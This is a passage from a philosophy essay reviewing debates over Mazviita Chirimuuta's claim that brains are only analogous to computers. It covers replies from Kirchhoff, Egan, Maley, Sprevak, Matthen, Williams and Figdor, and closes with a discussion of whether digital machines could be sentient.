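In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff uses the same function to argue against the literal interpretation. His *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* lists the function's idealisations. The formula treats the incoming light as continuous and free of noise. It applies the weights over an infinite area, because a Gaussian never reaches zero, and it assumes infinite precision. No neuron meets these conditions, so Kirchhoff concludes that the visual system does not literally compute the function. He compares the function to the ideal gas law, which sets the forces between molecules to zero. Physicists use the law without believing that real gases have no such forces.

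Egan replies that an idealised theory can still be approximately true, and that Kirchhoff's argument "proves too much", since laptops are also subject to noise and so wouldn't literally compute either. Maley, in *Comments on The Idealized Mind*, raises the same worry and extends it to measurement in general. The total current in a parallel circuit is the sum of the currents in its branches, but addition is an operation on abstract quantities, and the equation is an idealisation. Maley suggests that, on Kirchhoff's reasoning, the total would seem not to be literally the sum. Maley also points out that engineers can model how heat spreads through a computer, although spreading heat isn't one of its computations. So even if some computational models of the brain don't describe computations, the brain may still compute.

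In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff accepts that no actual computer can compute the exact function, since it can't store an infinite Gaussian or take a perfect derivative. But a computer can approximate the function to any finite precision, so he denies that his view implies that no physical system computes. He maintains there is no evidence that nervous systems compute.

This answer allows laptops to count as computing, but it undermines the original argument. If a laptop can compute a function by approximating it, then the infinities in the formula are no reason to deny that a retina computes it too, perhaps much more coarsely. Kirchhoff would need some other difference between laptops and retinas. In the discussion below his reply to Egan, Egan asks what a physical system could need beyond a causal organisation that someone can interpret as computing the function. Kirchhoff answers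 that it must also be true that the system computes the function, but he doesn't say what would make that true.

Laptops are less of a problem for Chirimuuta because she takes it as obvious, before any theory, that factory-made computers are computers. Her argument also depends on what Marr did with a particular set of recordings, not on a standard of exactness that no machine could meet.

### Levels of being and levels of explanation

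If a camera chip runs Marr's edge-finding procedure, whether it is doing the same thing as the retina depends on which version of multiple realisation one accepts. The classic version, which Chirimuuta calls MR 1.0, treats the computation as a level of being. She proposes to replace it with MR 2.0, which treats the computation only as a level of explanation.

Under MR 1.0, the chip must share any ability that the retina owes purely to its computation, whereas under MR 2.0 the shared description doesn't guarantee any similarity beyond what matters to the question that prompted it. For example, an explanation of how a retina recovers from bright light would need to mention its chemistry, and the chip would be of little help. Chirimuuta presents the analogical interpretation as an elaboration of MR 2.0.

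### Doing without a theory of implementation

Chirimuuta sees it as an advantage of her view that, unlike a formal realist, she doesn't need a theory of implementation to escape the triviality problem. She compares this to the liquid-drop model of the atomic nucleus. A physicist who believed that the nucleus literally was a drop of liquid would have to explain what its liquidity consisted in and why models that don't treat it as a liquid also predict successfully, but a physicist who thought it was only like a drop in some respects would not.

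Realists may object that a simplification is useful only if it captures the structure of the thing it simplifies. Chirimuuta replies that this assumes the point in dispute, since scientists get good predictions from many models they know are partly false. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers literal truth from usefulness alone, but it doesn't rule out that some useful models get the structure right.

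Richmond also does without a theory of implementation, but in a different way. On his account, computational explanation is a case of "domain transfer", in which people use tools from one field in another. Researchers have applied fluid dynamics to traffic jams without supposing that traffic is a fluid. Hospital teams have moved patients from surgery to intensive care using strategies borrowed from Formula 1 pit crews, and people can understand why that might help without a theory of what makes something a racing car.

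According to Richmond, neuroscientists need a language for describing the causal structure that produces the brain's flexible behaviour, and concepts for asking how that structure supports an ability such as memory or navigation. They borrow these from computer science, which offers wiring diagrams, state machines and neural networks, along with ways of thinking about them. The resulting explanations work if they describe the relevant causal structures well. For this account, Richmond writes, "there might as well be no such thing as a computer".

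But Richmond still takes these explanations to describe causal structures in the brain. So one can give up theories of implementation without accepting that the patterns in the models are ideal. Chirimuuta's view does have the advantage she claims over the literal interpretation, but that gives no reason to prefer it to Richmond's. To show that her view is preferable to his, she has to rely on cases like Marr's.

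Chirimuuta's formal idealism lets her decline to infer from a model's success that the brain computes, but she needs a further argument to conclude that it doesn't. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, objects that the book sometimes says without qualification that the real brain could not be a computer. He argues that, by her own standards, she could say this only from within another simplifying framework, which would have no better claim to be the true one.

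### Drayson's defence of realism

The philosopher Zoe Drayson challenges the more general case against realism in *Salvaging scientific realism* (2026). Haueis summarises two of her objections in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*. The first is to Chirimuuta's argument that the brain is too complex, changeable and irregular for simple models to be true of it. Drayson replies that a realist "can accommodate highly convoluted theories and irregular models", provided they give us knowledge of a world independent of our minds.

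Drayson is right that realism doesn't require the world to be simple. But this gives little support to a literal interpretation of the models neuroscientists use, because most of them aren't convoluted. Marr's function, for example, fits on one line. A realist who expects the true theory of the retina to be far messier concedes that Marr's model is a considerable simplification, and then has to argue, as Egan does, that it is still approximately true.

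Drayson's second objection is to the argument that neuroscientists gain their knowledge by handling and altering the brain for practical purposes. She allows that they may acquire it this way, but thinks this has no bearing on whether their conclusions are true. Similarly, a prospector may look for oil purely to get rich, but that motive doesn't affect whether the oil is there.

Chirimuuta replies to Drayson and the other commentators in *Responses to commentaries* (2026), which, according to its abstract on PhilPeople, is organised around the epistemology of science, metaphysical concerns and the relations between science, technology and philosophy. Her earlier work *Reorienting Realism* suggests an answer to the second objection. It lists several things that make one simplification more acceptable than another, including predictive accuracy, mathematical convenience and the technology that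 researchers hope to build. On this account, practical aims affect which models scientists accept as well as how they come up with them. Drayson's distinction still matters, though, because a scientist can accept a model as convenient without believing that it is true.

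## Replies from philosophers who hold that brains literally compute

Lande (2019), in the Aeon essay *Do You Compute?*, argues that the brain probably is a computer, though what exactly that means is unsettled. He considers "The brain computes" more a theoretical framework than a hypothesis. The framework supplies a formula, "The brain computes X", and researchers fill in the X to get mathematically precise, testable hypotheses, some of which have a lot of support (quoted in *The brain is a computer, but what is a computer?*, 2019). He adds that scientists understand many perceptual capacities in computational terms and have no viable alternative (quoted in ArtsJournal's *What Kind Of Computer Is The Brain?*).

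Chirimuuta accepts nearly all of this but not the conclusion. An experiment can favour one hypothesis about colour vision over another, but if both assume that the brain computes, the result doesn't test that assumption. Nor does the lack of an alternative framework show that this one is true, since researchers would also lack an alternative if it were only the one manageable simplification they had.

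Scientists often come to believe a framework because the hypotheses it generates keep succeeding, as happened with atomic theory. Chirimuuta needs a reason to treat computational models of the brain differently, and much of her case rests on how heavily they simplify it.

### Calculators and compilers

The philosopher Mark Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, accepts her account of simplification but denies that it counts against literal computation. He deliberately takes his examples from outside neuroscience. His argument runs roughly as follows:

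1. Pocket calculators and electronic computers literally compute.
2. The computational descriptions that people give of these machines are idealised and, strictly speaking, false.
3. So an idealised description can be a description of something that literally computes.
4. So the idealisation in models of the brain is no evidence that the brain doesn't literally compute.

The second premise applies even to a calculator, which seems simply to add. People idealise its behaviour when they say that it computes addition, because addition assigns a sum to each of infinitely many pairs of numbers. A calculator with an eight-digit display can accept only 10⁸ non-negative whole numbers, which make 10¹⁶ pairs, and it has no room for the answer to 99,999,999 + 1.

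Sprevak's other example is an optimising compiler, the software that translates a program people can read into instructions for a particular machine. To make the program run faster, the compiler may reorder its steps, replace reasoning with a look-up table, or add operations that might be useful. If a programmer writes a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the compiler may work out the total in advance and leave only an instruction to return 5050. Programmers still say the machine runs the code they wrote, and Sprevak says they mean this literally, at a suitable level of idealisation.

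The calculator example supports his point well, and Egan makes much the same point against Kirchhoff. The compiler example supports it less well. The machine returns the correct sum, 5050, but never runs the loop, so the programmer's description is right about the result but wrong about the steps. Many models of the brain also specify steps, so a neuroscientist's model could likewise get the results right even though the brain reaches them some other way.

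Sprevak also notes that a calculator can be described as adding only under certain conditions, which people maintain because they want to use it. The description would fail on the surface of the Sun, in a vat of sea water or inside a working MRI scanner. One of Chirimuuta's reasons for preferring analogy is that the likeness between brains and computers depends partly on researchers' aims. Sprevak's point weakens this reason, because human aims also help determine when it is right to describe a calculator as adding, and calculators literally compute.

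### Whether evolution worked like an engineer

In the comments below Sprevak's piece, Chirimuuta agreed that idealisation alone doesn't show that a system isn't computing. But she said we know that calculators compute because people make them so that their causal structure matches the formalism closely enough to be useful. She asked what makes us think that evolution "has operated like a computer engineer". She added that neuroscientists, unlike calculator users, simplify by treating a living organ as if it were a man-made device.

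This puts the burden of proof on the literalist, but it is more about how we know that something computes than about what makes it compute. Someone who dug up an unfamiliar machine could work out from its gears what it calculated, without learning who built it. Chirimuuta could answer that the finder is assuming that somebody built the machine to calculate something, and that neuroscientists have no right to assume this about the brain.

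Sprevak replied that natural selection can take the place of an engineer. An organism's needs to survive, keep itself intact and reproduce give rise to fairly well-defined computational problems, and evolutionary pressure would tune brains to solve them. This is a plausible account of how a computer could arise without a maker, but it doesn't show that one did, because selection also solves problems by other means. It shaped birds' wings to meet demands that aircraft designers meet with a great deal of calculation, yet the wings don't calculate. Even if selection tuned the brain to solve a problem, showing that the brain computes the solution still requires evidence about how the brain solves it.

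Mohan Matthen, another philosopher in the discussion, objected that Chirimuuta was making too much of the missing designer. He describes a calculator by means of a function, INT, that takes its physical states to expressions in arithmetic. If s is the calculator's state after someone has keyed in a sum and s′ is the state it moves to, then the calculator adds when

INT(s) = "x + y" and INT(s′) = "z", where z is the single numeral for the sum of x and y.

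For example, INT might take s to "5 + 7" and s′ to "12". A good calculator gets this right for any numbers it can be offered, so Matthen doesn't think its limited range makes "it adds" an idealisation. We know which INT to use for a calculator from its maker's intentions. A brain has no maker, but Matthen thinks it is "a big leap" to conclude from this that it has no INT, and a larger one to conclude that it is only analogous to a computer. The brain's biological functions may help us discover the mapping. He is inclined to think evolution has produced a computer, though he admits that this begs the question against Chirimuuta's chapter.

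Matthen is right that a mapping doesn't need a designer, but mappings are easy to find, as the rock that adds 5 and 7 shows. He says that brains compute under "suitable" INT functions, and the main difficulty is saying which ones are suitable. Chalmers's stricter definition of implementation would exclude the rock, but it might leave several mappings for the same piece of brain. If biological function then determines which mapping is correct, it helps determine what the brain computes, rather than just helping us to read a computation that was already there.

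### Function and material structure

Chirimuuta answered both of them with a different argument. She wrote that digital computers are designed so that people can treat hardware and software independently, so what the machine does is largely independent of its material structure. Evolution does not select for this separation, and in organisms the two generally depend on each other. In her exchange with Figdor, she gave the example of a folded protein, whose function depends on its shape. She calls this difference the crucial disanalogy between brains and digital machines, and also what makes the comparison so attractive as a simplification.

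Chirimuuta compares models of the brain with models of the weather. A weather simulation captures enough of the dependencies in the atmosphere to predict its behavior, but nobody thinks the program is weather. As she describes the literal interpretation, a model that represents only a few functional relationships can reproduce the brain's operations, not merely simulate them. The brain would then be unlike any other natural object, which she finds implausible.

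Comparing brains to the weather works only if thinking is more like raining than like adding. A computer simulating a storm produces no rain, but a phone simulating a calculator does produce the sum. People who believe that brains compute think at least some of what brains do is like the calculator's addition, so the comparison will not persuade them.

Literalists can also claim less than Chirimuuta supposes, namely that computing is one of the things brains do. A laptop literally computes, but it also warms the desk, which a description of its program leaves out. Similarly, part of the visual system could literally compute where edges are while its cells do many other things that depend on their chemistry. The interdependence of structure and function is good evidence that computation isn't all that matters about the brain, but weaker evidence that brains don't compute.

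Chirimuuta limited her argument to digital computers, because they are the ones most people know and the ones on which neuroscientists run their models. She allowed that the analogy with analog computers might be much closer, since their function depends more on their structure. So even if her argument succeeds, brains could literally compute in some other way.

### Maley's analog brain

Maley (2022) points out in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* that we can't use the mathematical theory of computation to determine which physical objects compute, any more than we can use number theory to determine how to count the clouds in a photograph. Maley therefore looks for what the machines that people already call computers have in common, including slide rules as well as electronic devices.

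Maley proposes that a physical system computes when a mechanism in it manipulates representations, and when that mechanism responds to and changes only the properties that do the representing. For example, a digital machine might represent the number 86 by its binary digits, 1010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog machine might represent it by a single circuit element at 86 volts. In both machines the voltage represents the number, so computing with the number means manipulating the voltage. Painting the circuit red isn't a computation, because the color doesn't represent the number. A light switch or a deadbolt has distinct states and changes between them in a regular way, but it doesn't compute, because its states don't represent anything.

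Maley applies this to the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by echolocation. The moth's ear produces spikes at a higher frequency when the sound is louder. The moth steers away from a faint sound, but flies erratically or folds its wings if the sound is loud enough. Maley says the spike frequency represents how close the bat is, and the moth's neural circuitry uses that frequency to select a behaviour. This would be analog computation, because one magnitude represents another.

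On these criteria, the claim that brains compute could turn out to be false, either because brains have no representations or because the mechanisms that manipulate representations also respond to other properties. Maley thinks that brains meet the criteria, but that much of what neurons do is not computation.

Chirimuuta's point about hardware and software doesn't count against this view. In *Two senses of medium independence*, Danielle Williams describes another of Maley's examples, the differential analyzer, a mechanical device that solves equations by rotating and displacing its parts. The parts' size, shape and location determine what they can represent, so a description that omitted these would omit part of the computation. In a 2022 commentary on Piccinini, Chirimuuta agreed with Maley that analog computation is medium dependent and argued that neural computation would be more like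 analog computation. She is more guarded in her 2026 paper on neuromorphic computing (building computers on principles taken from the brain), where she says that she isn't arguing that the brain is an analog computer and stays neutral on whether to call its information processing "computation" at all. She also notes that an analog integrating device would work as before if its metal disc were replaced with a rigid plastic one, but she doesn't expect to find a similar replacement for living neurons.

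Her account of the biology bears more directly on the word "only" in Maley's criteria. If signalling and self-maintenance share much of their chemistry, then the mechanisms that respond to spike frequency probably respond to many other things too. A strict reading of "only" would count that against the brain, but it would also count against laptops, which need fans because heat can disturb their voltages. Maley therefore has to allow some interference, and the question becomes how much interference a brain's mechanisms face and whether it is too much. Physiologists can investigate that, which makes it a better question than most in this dispute. Maley has also become less committed to the answer. Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, quotes a remark by Maley that perhaps natural systems can never compute, although many engineered ones do.

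### Williams on computationalism without literal models

Williams defends computationalism, the claim that at least part of cognition is computation, without insisting that the models are literally true. Chirimuuta holds that anyone who interprets the models literally is committed to computationalism and to a theory of implementation, and so has to deal with the triviality problem and multiple realisation. Williams disputes this connection in a 2026 commentary subtitled "Distinctions with a difference", whose abstract is on PhilPeople.

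According to Haueis's summary of the commentary, one can accept a mechanistic or even an analogical account on which cognitive systems compute, without believing that brains literally implement the computational descriptions in the models. One can also accept multiple realisation and still deny that AI computes and realises cognition in a strong sense.

Williams's paper on medium independence helps explain how the mechanistic version could work. Williams distinguishes two questions, which are when a physical system implements a particular formal structure, such as a Turing machine, and what separates systems that compute from systems that don't. He argues that Piccinini's mechanistic account answers only the second question. On that account, a system computes if it has the function of manipulating, according to a rule, states that one can specify without most of their physical details. A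 brain could satisfy this even if every existing model of it were wrong about which computation it performs.

The same paper distinguishes two ways a description can be abstract. The rules of chess are abstract because they don't mention any material. The philosopher John Haugeland pointed out that people could play the game on 64 rooftops with 32 radio-controlled helicopters. A scientist's sketch of a mechanism is abstract because the scientist has left details out.

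Chirimuuta uses this distinction in the neuromorphic paper. Engineers invented digital computers to carry out formal systems, but a model of a neuron is abstract only because it leaves out most of the neuron. She thinks philosophers often confuse the two cases and conclude that the brain must implement a formal system. Drayson had objected that computation is medium independent by definition, however much chemistry matters to how neurons carry it out. Chirimuuta replies that this gives no reason to think the brain implements a formal system. She also doubts that the mechanistic account can do without a theory of implementation.

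If it can, Williams's position is consistent, but it gives up much of what Lande and Sprevak were defending. Williams keeps the claim that brains compute by no longer inferring from a model's success that the brain performs the model's computation. Chirimuuta objects most to that inference, so she and Williams may disagree less than their labels suggest.

### General intelligence with sentience

In chapter 9 of the book, Chirimuuta extends the argument about structure to machines. She claims that models running on standard digital computers will never reproduce both general intelligence and sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, which so far only animals have shown. She grants that a conscious computer is logically possible but thinks the laws of nature rule it out. Her opponents include Chalmers and Susan Schneider, who think today's networks are not conscious but scaled-up versions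 could be.

Chirimuuta gave a short form of the argument in reply to Figdor. In living things function depends on structure, so replicating what a brain does, except very roughly, requires replicating some of the structure of its tissue. A model in a digital computer can reproduce very few of these structural properties, so it can't reproduce the full range of cognitive functions found in organisms. She leaves open how far brain-like hardware might get, but her bet is "not all the way".

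Figdor doesn't much like the idea that the material is irrelevant, and she agrees that current models are deficient. But she sees no support for the conclusion that no computer could be conscious. Perhaps a network with extra parameters, for the contribution of glia for instance, could capture whatever is essential to consciousness without duplicating a neuron. Saying that the features computers lack must be the ones that produce consciousness "merely identifies what's missing" from current networks with what consciousness requires. Until Chirimuuta can say which omitted features matter, the argument can't show that no computer could have them. Eric Schwitzgebel makes a similar complaint about biological naturalists in general, who think that consciousness needs a biological substrate. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), he observes that it isn't always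 clear which property of animals they have in mind, or why it matters.

Chirimuuta replied that brains rely on elaborate communication networks at many levels, and that there is no reason to think standard electronic components could duplicate these networks and work with neurons in real time. Figdor answered that the brain's complexity was never in dispute, and her answer is the stronger one. Chirimuuta's premise is that a machine must replicate "something" of the brain's structure, and artificial networks already replicate the pattern of connections. Her conclusion follows only if sentience depends on a part of the brain's structure that artificial networks leave out.

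In *The Details Might Just Matter*, Chirimuuta gives a separate reason to look for an explanation of consciousness among the omitted features. Computational explanations work by finding what brains and machines have in common, and machines aren't conscious, so the explanation probably lies in how brains differ from them. She compares the computational approach to searching for lost keys only where the streetlight shines. This is sensible advice about where to look, but it assumes that computers aren't conscious and doesn't show that a future computer couldn't be.

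In her 2026 paper, Chirimuuta partly meets Figdor's demand by naming chemical signalling as an omitted detail that matters. Following Rosa Cao, she stresses that each neuron has many chemical sensors. She also bases her argument on the resources required rather than on impossibility. She calls a system practically medium independent if some formal description accounts for all its known capacities and people could implement that description in a fundamentally different material with the resources they could reasonably expect to have. Today's network models of brain areas can be implemented with such resources, but they do not account for all the known capacities. A description that included every relevant molecule might do so, but she thinks running it would take far too much energy. A brain uses about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster can use two million.

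She concludes from this that human-like general intelligence on digital hardware, including consciousness and understanding, is "not feasible". She means only an AI that gets there by approximating the brain's own supposed algorithms, and she allows that artificial networks may already have an alien form of intelligence. She also says that nobody has yet worked out how much computation it would take to simulate the chemical signalling in a single circuit, so the strength of the limit is unknown. Chemistry that matters to learning or attention might not matter to sentience, and this is the part of Figdor's question that remains unanswered.

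According to Haueis, Zed Adams and Jake Browning's contribution to the 2026 symposium asks whether Chirimuuta thinks brains are "too messy" to copy or "too neat", and whether the two arguments are compatible. On the first argument, processes inside neurons, such as chemical modulation, affect attention and action and are so intertwined that no digital system could emulate them. On the second, brains use energy far more efficiently than the best computers.

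The neuromorphic paper suggests that the physical peculiarities of cells that save energy in signalling also make brains look messy to anyone trying to model them. But the argument from intertwined processes and the argument from energy don't support equally strong conclusions. More electricity won't help if the processes are too intertwined to emulate at all, whereas cheaper power or better hardware could remove an energy obstacle, unless the energy required is more than the physical world could supply.
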